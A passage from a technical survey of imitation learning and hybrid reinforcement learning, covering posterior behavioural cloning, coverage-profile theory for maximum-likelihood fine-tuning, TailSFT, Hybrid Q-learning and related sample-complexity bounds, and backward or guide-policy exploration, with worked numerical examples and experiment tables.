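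| Recorded presses of each button | Plain clone | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 2 / 0 / 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 60% / 20% / 20% |
| 9 / 1 / 0 | 90% / 10% / 0% | 77% / 15% / 8% |
| 1000 / 0 / 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.1% / 0.1% |

An unused button gets a probability of 20% after two visits and 0.1% after a thousand. Even so, the estimate is too noisy for long tasks such as the twenty-step lock. Posterior behavioural cloning therefore mixes it with the plain clone, giving the smoothed estimate a weight of

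α = 1 / max{A, H, log(Hn)}.

On the lock this weight is 1/20. After one demonstration, the mixture succeeds in 71% of episodes, while the smoothed estimate alone succeeds in one of 3,300. After a hundred demonstrations, the mixture succeeds in 99% and the smoothed estimate in 82%. In the three-button example, when none of the 16 demonstrations includes the rarer buttons, the smoothed estimate gives each of those buttons a probability of 1/19, or about 5.3%. The mixture gives each 1.8%, which is almost the demonstrator's own rate.

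The main theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues guarantees that the mixture's value is within order H²S log n / n of the demonstrator's, just like the plain clone's. With high probability it also covers every action that the demonstrator takes less often than about 1/A of the time with γ of about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms. For more common actions, the extra sampling cost can reach A(A + H). Unlike with uniform noise, the coverage does not collapse as n grows. (The theorem uses somewhat heavier smoothing than adding 1 when Hn is large compared with e^A.)

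A lower bound shows that this is close to the best possible. Suppose the first of A buttons gives a reward of 1, the rest give nothing, and the demonstrator presses one particular worthless button with probability 1/(2n) in each episode. The data usually do not reveal which one. To be sure of covering it, the learner has to keep some probability on every worthless button, which lowers its expected reward. If the total loss can be at most of order log n / n, the learner can give each worthless button a probability of about log n / (nA). Dividing this by the demonstrator's 1/(2n) gives a γ of order log n / A. The mixture nearly matches this limit when H is no larger than A.

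These guarantees apply to single actions. When a good sequence needs several actions missing from the demonstrations, their probabilities multiply. On the lock, the mixture gives an unseen button a probability of 1/60 after one visit, so a sequence that needs three such presses has a probability of at most 1/216,000.

### The robot experiments

A robot arm's movements are continuous and it is rarely in exactly the same state twice, so counting does not work. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train many small predictors, each on a different resampling of the demonstrations, and measure how much their predictions vary in each state. They add random noise of that size to the recorded actions and train a policy on the result with ordinary behavior cloning. The predictors agree in states with plenty of similar data, so the actions there get little noise.

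In one of their tests, a single policy learns from demonstrations of 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark. The robot then practises each task, learns to estimate which actions lead to success, and at each step chooses the best of N actions sampled from its policy.

| Training method | Success before practice | After 1,000 practice episodes | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
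| Same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Noise where predictors disagree | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

After 2,000 episodes, uniform noise produces about two-fifths of posterior cloning's improvement over plain cloning, which means much of the benefit comes from having any variety at all. The differences are smaller on the three Robomimic tasks, where each policy learns only one task. After 2,000 episodes, posterior cloning raises success from 68% to 81% on the easiest task but only from 54% to 57% on the hardest. On one task, uniform noise does slightly better than posterior cloning after 1,000 episodes (78% against 75%).

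They also trained a physical arm on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice episodes, the plain clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, while the posterior clone improved from 7 to 13. On a related task, picking up a banana, the plain clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. Twenty trials are too few for precise comparisons, but the ordering is the same as in simulation.

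On the easiest Robomimic task, the posterior clone's gain came from giving better actions to choose from, and wider exploration during practice did not help. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this by separating the policy that collects practice data from the policy that proposes actions afterwards. Practising with the plain clone and then choosing among the posterior clone's actions gave 83% success, about the same as using the posterior clone for both. Practising with the posterior clone and then choosing among the plain clone's actions gave only 29%. This complicates the explanation that the three-button example suggests, which is that the plain clone's practice episodes are useless because they never include the right action.

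### Maximum likelihood and the coverage profile

Chen and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary cloning. They use the coverage profile, which measures the share of the demonstrator's responses that the clone is at least N times less likely to produce than the demonstrator is. Their simplest example is a demonstrator who gives an unusual response with probability p and an ordinary one otherwise. The clone copies the observed frequency. With p = 1% and 100 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that the unusual response never appears. The clone then gives it zero probability, and the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the clone is infinite. But the coverage profile is 0.01 at every N, because the missing response makes up 1% of the demonstrator's responses.

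For any p, the profile is at most of order log(1/δ) / n with probability at least 1 − δ. If n is well above 1/p, the clone's estimate of p is probably at least p/2, so the clone covers the unusual response at N just above 2. If n is smaller than that, the clone may miss the response, but p is then at most of order 1/n.

The main theorem extends this to any set Π of candidate models that contains the demonstrator's policy. For N ≥ 8, the model that makes the demonstrations most likely satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

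Cov_N ≲ (1 / log N) · min over ε of [log M(ε) / n + ε] + [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)] / n.

Here c is a constant, and M(α) is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in Π is within α of one of them in the log-probability of every response. M(α) is larger when the models in Π are more varied. If Π is finite, the bound is at most of order log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The argument relies on how much a model's log-likelihood falls when it gives the demonstrator's responses too little probability. Suppose a model makes 5% of 1,000 training responses at least 100 times less likely than the demonstrator does. Each of these 50 responses lowers its log-likelihood, relative to the demonstrator's, by at least log 100 ≈ 4.6, for a total of at least 230. To be chosen, the model would have to make up this deficit by fitting accidents of the sample in the other responses. The gain from doing so is only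 of order log|Π|, which is about 14 for a million candidate models, so the learner will almost certainly choose another model. The bound has a factor of 1/log N because the loss per response grows with log N, where N is the ratio set at 100 in this example. The last term of the bound covers responses that never appeared in the training data and so could not lower the log-likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that neither term can be removed in general.

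Response length does not appear explicitly in the direct bound on coverage, whereas KL can grow in proportion to it. For one family of models with a single parameter, Chen and colleagues prove that KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least a quarter. With H = 1,000 tokens and n = 100 demonstrations, this lower bound is 2.5. A coverage bound derived from a KL of 2.5 would guarantee a profile of 0.1 only at about N = 2 × 10¹¹. The direct bound for such models gives about 0.08 at N = 100, ignoring constants and the log(1/δ) term, and doubling the length adds less than 0.01.

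For models with more parameters than data, a proven bound on coverage has the main term √(σ² / (n log N)), where σ² measures the inherent uncertainty in the demonstrator's choice of tokens. A long response can have a small σ² if nearly every token is predictable. In the worst case, σ² grows in proportion to the response length H, and the learner needs at least order H demonstrations.

These results assume that training finds the maximum-likelihood model exactly. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data can leave a coverage profile of order H/(n log N), which again depends on the length H. This happens because some prompts produce much larger gradients than others, so no single step size suits all of them. Rescaling each batch's gradient to limit its size removes the dependence on length.

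In the path-finding experiments described earlier, longer paths raised KL but not the coverage profile, as the theory predicts. When the model could not tell two groups of graphs apart, however, coverage got worse late in training. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the model can represent the demonstrator's policy.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to choose a better checkpoint from such a training run. They compare each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out demonstrations that it makes at least N times less likely than the other does. They then choose the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. This method needs only the models' probabilities, and in the experiment it chose checkpoints with a better chance of finding the demonstrator's path in N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL.

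### How both results can be true

The three-button example satisfies the theorem of Chen and colleagues even when cloning fails completely. If 16 demonstrations contain neither of the rarer buttons, the clone's coverage profile is 0.04 at every N, meaning that it covers 96% of what the demonstrator does. But all of the reward is in the other 4%, so best-of-N sampling fails however large N is.

The two papers also agree that the learner needs a few times 1/q demonstrations to avoid losing something the demonstrator does with probability q. Here the demonstrator presses the paying button 2% of the time, so the profile has to be below 0.02 to guarantee that the clone hasn't lost it. With a failure probability of δ = 5%, log(1/δ)/n falls below 0.02 at about n = 150 demonstrations. Calculated directly, the chance that the paying button never appears is 72% with 16 demonstrations, 13% with 100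 and 0.004% with 500.

Wagenmaker and colleagues require coverage of every action in every state, including actions too rare to appear in the data. Chen and colleagues instead average over the demonstrator's responses and allow a small share to be missing. Their standard suits a demonstrator who is often right.

The posterior clone can cover actions missing from the demonstrations because it gives every action some probability. This works with three buttons but not with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. After one visit to a piece of text, the mixture would give each unseen token a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their approach helps language models. A language model does have an advantage over a robot with no training before its first demonstration, because its earlier training already indicates which continuations are plausible.

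### Leaving out what the model has already learned

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses this earlier knowledge to preserve coverage during supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every demonstration, even those the model can already produce, which can take probability away from other good responses. TailSFT skips the demonstrations whose probability has risen most since training began.

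Before training, it records the model's loss on each demonstration, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the response. At every training step it computes the current loss for each demonstration in the batch and subtracts the starting loss. It then drops a chosen fraction of the batch, starting with the largest decreases, and trains on the rest as usual. Suppose it drops half of this batch:

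| Demonstration | Loss at start | Loss now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

TailSFT skips A and D. A filter that used only the current loss would skip B and D, although B has barely changed since the start.

The supporting theorem applies to a simplified version of this rule with a single prompt. The initial model π₀ gives some probability to a set of correct responses, and the demonstrator follows π₀ restricted to that set. Training on a response stops once its probability reaches β times its initial value. Among all policies that satisfy this rule, the learner takes the one closest to π₀ in KL divergence. Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of β, the resulting coverage profile is never worse, and sometimes strictly better, than that of standard fine-tuning or of a filter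 that stops every response at the same fixed probability.

For example, suppose π₀ gives three correct answers probabilities of 4%, 4% and 2% and puts the other 90% on wrong answers. The demonstrator then gives the correct answers probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Five demonstrations contain the first answer four times, the second once and the third never. Standard fine-tuning matches these frequencies, giving the answers probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%. At N = 2 it fails to cover the second and third answers, so its profile is 0.6. The filtered rule with β = 6 gives them 24%, 24% and 1.1%, and its profile is 0.2.

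However, standard fine-tuning answers correctly every time in this example, and the filtered model only 49% of the time. In general, standard fine-tuning cannot be wrong in the theorem's setting, because there is only one prompt and the model repeats only correct demonstrations. The theorem therefore establishes better coverage of the demonstrator but not a higher reward. Experiments with many prompts are needed to determine whether the extra coverage is useful.

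Malladi and colleagues first tried a path-finding task like that of Chen and colleagues, with eight valid paths per graph and a reward for only one of them. Standard fine-tuning was best with a single attempt, but all three filters did substantially better than it with eight attempts. TailSFT was slightly weaker than the other two filters. Every demonstration had the same room for improvement at the start, so comparing with the initial loss added only noise.

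They then fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, on one set of mathematics demonstrations and three sets of programming demonstrations. They tested each resulting model on several benchmarks, for a total of 18 comparisons. The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and TailSFT improved it in 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on CruxEval-O, a test of predicting a program's output, where pass@16 rose from 24.2% to 41.0% with one of the programming datasets. On recent problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. Success on a single attempt (pass@1) rose in nine comparisons and fell in nine.

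The three failures were on OMEGA-500, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The score on OMEGA-500, a mathematics benchmark, hardly changed (−0.2 points). After training on OpenCodeInstruct, scores on the two programming benchmarks fell by 2.7 points on HumanEval+ and 1.1 points on LiveCodeBench.

To predict when TailSFT will help, Malladi and colleagues compare the initial model with one that has had standard fine-tuning. For each problem that the initial model solves sometimes but not always, they estimate each model's chance of success in 16 attempts as 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is its single-attempt success rate. If p falls from 10% to 2% during fine-tuning, this estimate drops from 81% to 28%. They then divide the sum of all the drops by the sum of all the rises. The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons, meaning that standard fine-tuning had lost more than it gained. On the problems used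 for the ratio, TailSFT improved pass@16 in ten of those 11 comparisons and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved pass@16 in several comparisons with a ratio below 1, so a low ratio does not rule out a benefit.

Finally, they continued training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that grades several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The model made four attempts at each prompt. The table shows pass@1 before and after this stage.

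| Benchmark and demonstrations | Standard, before | TailSFT, before | Standard, after | TailSFT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (hardest level) | 24.8% | 25.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| MBPP+, BigCode | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| MBPP+, Magicoder | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| MBPP+, OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

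On the programming benchmark MBPP+, the TailSFT models started with lower single-attempt scores but finished ahead after reinforcement learning with all three sets of demonstrations. Choosing the starting model by its single-attempt score would therefore have meant choosing the worse one each time. However, all five comparisons use benchmarks on which TailSFT had already raised pass@16. Malladi and colleagues did not report results after reinforcement learning for the three cases in which TailSFT had not raised it.

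## Adding logged data to online learning with rewards

In the experiments described so far, the learner fits a policy to demonstrations and then continues training without them. Hybrid reinforcement learning keeps the logged data and combines them with the learner's own experience. Each logged record contains a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. The records can come from any policy, good or bad. Theorists ask how much these records reduce the number of new episodes the learner needs.

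### Hybrid Q-learning

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, propose a simple method, Hybrid Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate f_h(s, a) of the total reward from step h onwards if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The estimate starts at zero everywhere. In each round, the learner acts greedily, choosing the action with the highest estimate in every state, and adds one new record per step to the pool. It then refits the estimate by least squares on the whole pool, working backwards from the last step:

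minimise over f_h: Σ (over pooled records) [f_h(s, a) − r − max_{a′} f_{h+1}(s′, a′)]²

The target is the recorded reward r plus the best that the learner expects from the next state s′.

The learner keeps the logs in the pool until the end, and the theorem assumes at least as many logged records as new ones. If the learner used the logs only to set its initial estimate, the new records would eventually outweigh them, and the learner could forget what it had learned from the logs. In practice, Song and colleagues draw a fixed number of logged records for every update.

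The regret bound depends on the Bellman error, which is the difference between f_h(s, a) and the value that f's own estimates one step later imply for the same action. The coverage coefficient C_π is the largest ratio, over all candidates f, of the amount by which f underestimates policy π's actions, summed over steps, to the size of f's errors on the logs (the square root of the summed mean squares). In the two-step lock from earlier, where the data policy presses the right button 80% of the time at step 1 and 10% at step 2, the best policy's coefficient is √(1/0.8 + 1/0.08) ≈ 3.7 if the candidates can represent any values.

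For any comparison policy π_e, Song and colleagues prove that with high probability

Σ_t [V(π_e) − V(π_t)] ≲ max{C_{π_e}, 1} · V_max · √(d · H² · T · log|F|),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and F is the set of candidate estimates. The bilinear rank d roughly counts the independent ways in which a policy can expose errors in an estimate. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the GOLF result did. Liu and colleagues show that a coverage condition can replace the assumption about rank.

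The policy π_e does not have to be the one that produced the logs. If half the records come from an expert and half from random actions, the learner still competes with the expert, whereas a policy trained by behavior cloning would copy the mixture.

### Why the learner need not explore on purpose

The learner's shortfall in one round splits into two parts:

V(π_e) − V(π_t) = [V(π_e) − predicted value of π_t] + [predicted value of π_t − V(π_t)]

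The first part is large only if the estimate undervalues what π_e does. The logs prevent this because they include those states and actions. The second part is large only if the learner overestimates its own policy. When it runs that policy, it receives less reward than estimated and corrects the estimate. Each round therefore produces either a policy about as good as π_e or data that exposes an error in the estimate, and the rank d limits how often the estimate can be badly wrong.

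Online algorithms usually get the first guarantee from optimism, which is hard to compute in large problems. Hybrid Q-learning needs only least-squares regression. Song and colleagues know of no purely online or purely offline method that is efficient in this sense without assuming much stronger coverage.

They use a small example to show why logs alone are not enough. From a starting state, the left button leads to room B, where either button gives a reward of 1, and the right button leads to room C, where only one button does. The logs cover the starting state and room B, so they include everything the best policy needs. The learner has two candidate estimates, which disagree about which button gives the reward in room C. Both fit the logs perfectly, and both give room C a value of 1. An offline learner may therefore choose room C and press the wrong button every time it acts. A hybrid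 learner that makes this mistake gets a reward of 0 and rejects the wrong candidate.

Song and colleagues also tested methods on a 100-step lock with ten actions per step and noisy, high-dimensional observations. In one dataset, the states came from the best policy but the actions were random. Cloning and Conservative Q-Learning, an offline method, both failed. Hybrid Q-learning solved the lock with 500,000 logged records and at most 25 million new ones, in total a fifth to a tenth of what the best online method needed.

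On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, cloning was competitive when at least 80% of the records came from an expert, so imitation alone was a reasonable choice there. When half the records were random, only Hybrid Q-learning did well. With 100,000 logged records, it learned more than ten times faster than Random Network Distillation, an online method. However, Song and colleagues had used that method to train the expert, so the comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the logs.

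### When the logs are poor

The bound on the number of episodes grows with the square of C, so it is 100 times as large when C is 10 as when C is 1. Lowering C below 1 brings no benefit, because the bound uses max{C, 1}. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) compares the result with online learning in linear problems, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Hybrid Q-learning's guarantee is of order max{C², 1} · d³H⁵/ε² episodes, while the paper's own method needs at most about d²H⁶/ε² without logs. With d = 50 and H = 10, the hybrid bound is five times as large, even if C is 1 and the logs are unlimited.

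A greedy learner can perform badly here, although a loose bound alone does not prove it. Suppose the logs for a lock contain no success. An estimate of zero everywhere fits every record, so a greedy learner can keep pressing the same wrong buttons indefinitely, while an optimistic learner would try the others.

### A limit on mixing the two approaches

In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie and colleagues give the learner a reference policy μ instead of a fixed dataset. The learner can run μ or any other policy, and every episode counts as a cost. It could run only μ and apply the pessimistic offline algorithm from earlier, at a cost of about H³SC*/ε² episodes. It could also ignore μ and explore from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε². Their lower bound is of order

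H³S · min{C*, A} / ε²,

so in the worst case no mixture of the two can do better than the cheaper one by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a problem with about HS separate choices, each with A options. The best option is always among the first K = min{C*, A}, and the reference μ picks uniformly among them. The reference therefore shows which options are worth testing but not which is best, so the learner still has to test all K.

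The reference is still useful. With A = 50 and C* = 4, it reduces the number of episodes needed from 50 units to 4, and the theorem only rules out going well below 4. A clone of μ would need no episodes, but it would make the right choice only a quarter of the time. A learner that does not know whether C* is below A can try both approaches and test the resulting policies, using roughly twice as many episodes as the more efficient approach alone.

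The result concerns the hardest problem with a given C*, so a mixture may do better on easier ones. It requires C* ≥ 2, which leaves out near-optimal experts. It also counts every run of μ as data to be collected, although a company with years of old logs already has those runs. The offline method reaches the stated rate only for errors below about H^(−2.5), or 0.0006 when H = 20. For larger errors, a gap remains between the theorem's lower bound and the offline method's guarantee.

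### A reference that covers only the beginning

The limit also assumes that μ covers the best policy at every step. Xie and colleagues show that mixing can help when μ covers only the first h⋆ steps, with a concentrability of C over those steps. Their algorithm, HOOVI, starts by learning the end of the task. It runs μ for h⋆ steps, explores optimistically from there, and produces both a policy for the remaining steps and a cautious estimate of its value. It then runs μ again to collect data on the first h⋆ steps and applies the pessimistic offline method to them, using the cautious estimate as the reward for reaching each state at the handover. For small enough ε, the total is about

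[H² · h⋆ · S · C + (H − h⋆)³ · S · A · C²] / ε² episodes.

The factor C² arises because the best policy may reach a handover state up to C times as often as μ does. To compensate, the estimates at that state must be C times more accurate, which takes C² times as many episodes.

With H = 20, A = 10 and C = 2, the costs in units of S/ε² are:

| Steps that μ covers | HOOVI | Exploring from scratch |
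|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14,720 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 48,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 139,000 | 80,000 |

A simpler idea is to follow μ for h⋆ steps, take random actions afterwards and give the data to an offline algorithm. The data's concentrability can grow like A^(H−h⋆), so even if μ covers the first 18 steps, the sample requirement could reach 1.6 million units.

### Counting only the new episodes

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano treat the logs as free and count only new episodes. They define an offline-to-online concentrability coefficient, which combines the logs with T new episodes:

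C_o2o(T) = min over exploration plans, max over policies π of (remaining uncertainty about π) / max{V(π⋆) − V(π), ε}²

The denominator reflects how easy it is to reject a suboptimal policy. The closer a policy is to the best one, the more precise an estimate the learner needs to rule it out. The learner needs enough new episodes to bring the coefficient below 1/β, where β depends on the size of the problem.

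In a one-step problem with separate actions, this comes to about β / max{gap, ε}² observations of each action, where the gap is how far the action falls short of the best. Suppose ε = 0.1 and three actions have gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The learner then needs 100β, 100β and 4β observations of them, respectively. If the logs contain 100β observations of the first action and 60β of the second, the learner needs 40β + 4β = 44β new ones, compared with 204β without logs.

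The FTPedel algorithm starts with a large set of policies and repeatedly discards those that are clearly worse than the rest. It explores only where the logged and new data together are insufficient to compare the remaining policies. The number of new episodes it needs matches a lower bound up to factors of the horizon H and smaller terms, and is never much higher than for the same method without logs. However, the algorithm has to list every candidate policy, which is infeasible for all but the smallest problems.

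In one of the paper's examples, combining logged and online data works better than using either alone. Each episode leads to one of two rooms. In the first, the actions are so similar that comparing them takes about 1/ε² observations of each, but the logs already contain that many. In the second, a few tries of each action would be enough to compare them, but the logs include only one of the three actions. Learning from the logs alone leaves an error of order √ε, and learning only online takes order 1/ε² episodes. FTPedel, which uses both, needs at most order 1/ε^{8/5}. With ε = 0.01 and constants ignored, the logs alone give an error of 0.1, online learning takes 10,000 episodes and the combination takes about 1,600.

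FTPedel also has to guarantee that its answer is good, which can take many more samples than finding a good answer. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano consider a problem with A buttons, where the first is best and the others are worse by 3ε. The logs contain many presses of the first button and none of the others. A pessimistic learner or a clone would correctly choose the first button from the logs alone. But to certify that choice with failure probability δ, any learner must press each of the other buttons about log(1/δ)/ε² times. With ten buttons and ε = δ = 0.05, that is roughly 10,800 presses in total, ignoring constants.

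### Splitting the problem into covered and uncovered parts

Logs often cover some of an environment well and the rest hardly at all. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) introduced the idea of analysing the two parts separately, for problems with finitely many states and actions. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (Tan and Xu, 2024) achieves a similar split with a much simpler algorithm. Tan and Xu run GOLF, the optimistic algorithm described earlier, with the logs already in its memory.

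The split exists only in the proof. In the covered part, the logs limit the error of every estimate that the algorithm still considers plausible. In the uncovered part, the usual argument for online learning applies. Since the proof works for any split, the bound holds for the best one, even though the algorithm does not know what it is. With finitely many states and actions, and ignoring logarithms, the regret over N_on new episodes is at most of order

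√(H⁵ · S · A · N_on) × [√(c_off · N_on / N_off) + √U],

where N_off is the number of logged episodes and U is the largest number of uncovered state-action pairs at any step. The coefficient c_off is the all-policy concentrability of the covered part.

Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, so each step has 100 pairs. For 80 of them, the concentrability ratio is at most 20. For another 15 it is as high as 400, and the logs never visit the last five. With 1,000 new episodes, the bracket in the bound takes these values:

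| Logged episodes | Cover no pairs | Cover 80 | Cover 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 18.6 | 65.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.9 | 22.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

For example, with 10,000 logged episodes, counting 80 pairs as covered gives √(20 × 0.1) + √20 ≈ 5.9. With only 100 episodes, the logs are too few to help, so the best split counts no pairs as covered. With 100,000, the best split also counts the rarely visited pairs as covered.

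The table shows how the bound changes with the amount of logged data, but the bound is very loose. With H = 10, the common factor at 1,000 new episodes is 100,000, while the largest possible regret is 10,000. If there are always ten times as many logged episodes as new ones, the bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 3.5 million new episodes. At the same ratio, imitating an expert who loses 0.5 of a possible 10 per episode has a lower guaranteed regret until about 1.4 billion new episodes. The algorithm would probably overtake imitation much sooner, but the theorem does not prove this.

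Tan and Xu acknowledge that their bound can be looser than the best possible rates by a factor of up to H²SA under the square root. The gain in the table is therefore over the corresponding bound for GOLF, not over the best known bound for online learning. They also require the logs to cover every policy within the covered part, while *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* requires them to cover only one good policy there.

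### Gains in linear problems

*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2024) improves on the best rate for online learning in linear problems. The features of the part the logs don't cover span d_on independent directions. When logs are plentiful, regret grows like √(d_on · d · H³ · N_on) instead of the online rate √(d² · H³ · N_on). If a quarter of the directions remain uncovered (d_on = d/4), the bound falls by half.

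However, the theorem requires at least order d¹³H¹⁴ episodes each of logged and new data. With ten features and ten steps, this is about 10²⁷ episodes of each, so the result shows what is possible in principle but gives no guarantee for datasets of realistic size.

This does not contradict the limit in *Policy Finetuning*. Xie and colleagues let the learner choose how many episodes to spend on the reference policy and assume this policy covers the best one everywhere. Tan and colleagues take the amount of logged data as given and do not require full coverage.

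A second algorithm in the same paper ignores rewards while it explores. It visits the states and actions that the logs cover poorly, then runs a pessimistic offline method on the logged and new data together. It produces one fixed policy, unlike the online-to-batch technique, which returns a randomly chosen one. The data also remain useful if the reward changes. However, the algorithm can perform badly while it explores.

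### Good logs for the final policy and for regret

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, express the value of logs as a number of extra episodes. Their learner acts optimistically on the pooled data while it practises and chooses its final policy pessimistically. Ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, they prove:

Shortfall of the final policy ≲ 1 / √(N_off / C_best + N_on)

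Regret ≲ N_on / √(N_off / C_poor + N_on)

The coefficients measure how much harder it is to estimate another policy's value from the logs than that of the policy that produced them. C_best is the coefficient for the best policy, and C_poor is the coefficient for the suboptimal policy whose value is hardest to estimate. With 10,000 logged episodes, 1,000 new ones and C_best = 4, the logs count as 2,500 extra episodes, so the bound on the final policy's shortfall drops by a factor of √3.5 ≈ 1.9. Lower bounds show that both formulas have the right order for some problems.

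Logs from the best policy give C_best = 1, so each logged episode counts in full towards the final policy, but they may not reduce regret. If the expert never does what poorer policies do, C_poor is infinite and the regret bound is the same as with no logs. (The paper gives C_poor as 0 in this case, but its formula yields the stated result only if C_poor is infinite.) The learner has no information that the logs came from an expert, so it still tries the alternatives. In one of the paper's experiments, with random environments of five states and ten actions, logs from the best policy made regret slightly worse than with no logs, because the optimistic learner favoured actions it had no data on.

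A clone of that expert would have had no regret. Huang and colleagues reply that imitation fails when the logs come from a poor policy, and they want a guarantee that holds in every case. Someone who has good reason to trust the expert doesn't need that guarantee and incurs extra regret by using a method that provides it.

They present their bounds as tighter than those based on splitting, but the worst-covered policy determines their single coefficient. In the example with 100 pairs, suppose some poor policy often visits one of the five pairs missing from the logs. C_poor is then about as large as N_off, so the logs count as roughly one extra episode of online learning, even though they cover the other 95 pairs. The logged data on those 95 pairs still tightens the split bound.

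### When the logs contain no rewards

Hybrid Q-learning needs the reward r for its regression, and demonstrations don't include it. On the lock, an estimate of zero everywhere fits any number of demonstrations without recorded rewards, so a greedy learner won't necessarily repeat the expert's sequence.

If a person or a program can grade a recorded trajectory, the simplest solution is to grade the demonstrations. This takes one grade per demonstration and no new episodes, and the results above then apply. Otherwise, the learner can clone the expert, run the clone and record the rewards. Those episodes count toward the learner's total, as they do in *Policy Finetuning*, although the demonstrations have already revealed some of the transitions. The reward-free exploration of Tan and colleagues can also use demonstrations directly, because it uses only the states and actions in the data and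 doesn't need rewards until a policy is chosen.

Even with grades, expert demonstrations provide little of the coverage that the split bound requires. An expert who always takes the same action in a given state covers at most 20 of the 100 pairs in the example, leaving at least 80 uncovered. The bracket therefore cannot fall below √80 ≈ 8.9, compared with 10 for no logs, so even unlimited demonstrations improve the bound by at most 11%. Pooling treats the expert's action as one more observation, without using the fact that an expert chose it.

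## Starting exploration from states the expert reached

A demonstration records the states along a route to success. If a learner can start an episode partway along that route, it does not have to find the whole route by chance. It can start one step from the end, learn that step, then start one step earlier, and so on. Unlike pooling, this method uses the fact that an expert chose the route.

### Learning the lock backwards

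If the learner can start an episode in the live state at any step, it can solve the twenty-step lock with two buttons and a visible dead end by working backward. It starts at step 20, where a single press remains, and finds the right button in at most two tries. Next it starts at step 19, tries a button there and finishes with the press it has just learned, which again takes at most two tries. Working back to step 1 takes at most 40 tries in total, compared with about a million on average when pressing at random from the beginning.

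In general, backward learning takes at most H × A tries instead of about A^H. For a 100-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 5 million tries instead of about 10⁴⁷⁰.

The learner can also start each episode at a random step, rather than follow the order strictly, and guess at every step it has not yet learned. One episode in 20 then begins exactly one step before the part it already knows, so the learner needs at most H² × A = 800 episodes on average.

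But if the recording includes the expert's presses, copying them opens the lock with no tries. Backward learning is worth the tries it takes only when copying isn't enough. This can happen when the recording shows states but not actions, as a video does, or when the expert reaches good states but then chooses bad actions. Copying a few long solutions may also make a language model lose the variety it needs for later exploration.

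### Why the expert's states are the right ones

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that draw their starting states from a restart distribution instead of always starting at the beginning. Their guarantee weakens as the best policy visits some states much more often than the restart distribution supplies them. It rests on a formula now known as the performance difference lemma:

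V(π⋆) − V(π) = Σ_h average over states s that π⋆ visits at step h of [Q_h^π(s, π⋆(s)) − Q_h^π(s, π(s))]

Here Q_h^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s at step h and following π afterwards. The learner's total shortfall is therefore a sum of gaps at states that the best policy visits.

Suppose a learner on the two-step lock presses the right button 80% of the time at step 1 and 10% of the time at step 2. It succeeds in 8% of episodes, so its shortfall is 0.92. At the start, always pressing the right button would raise its chance of success from 0.08 to 0.1, a gap of 0.02. In the live state at step 2, always pressing the right button would raise the chance from 0.1 to 1, a gap of 0.9. These two gaps add up to the full shortfall of 0.92, with no contribution from the dead end.

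With the same numbers, a gap of 0.02 at step 1 is hard to detect in noisy results. Starting from the end helps because that gap grows to 0.2 once the learner has mastered step 2.

### Reaching those states with a guide policy

Engineers usually cannot place a robot and everything around it in an arbitrary state. In Jump-Start RL, Uchendu and colleagues replace the reset with a guide policy, which may be cloned from the demonstrations. The guide acts for the first h steps of each episode, and the learner takes over for the rest. The value of h starts close to the full length of the task and shrinks as the learner improves.

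Keeping the guide separate from the learner protects it from misleading value estimates. Starting the learner from the clone and continuing training is simpler, but this often fails for methods that also estimate values. When Uchendu and colleagues paired a competent policy with an untrained value estimate, the misleading estimates quickly destroyed the policy's performance.

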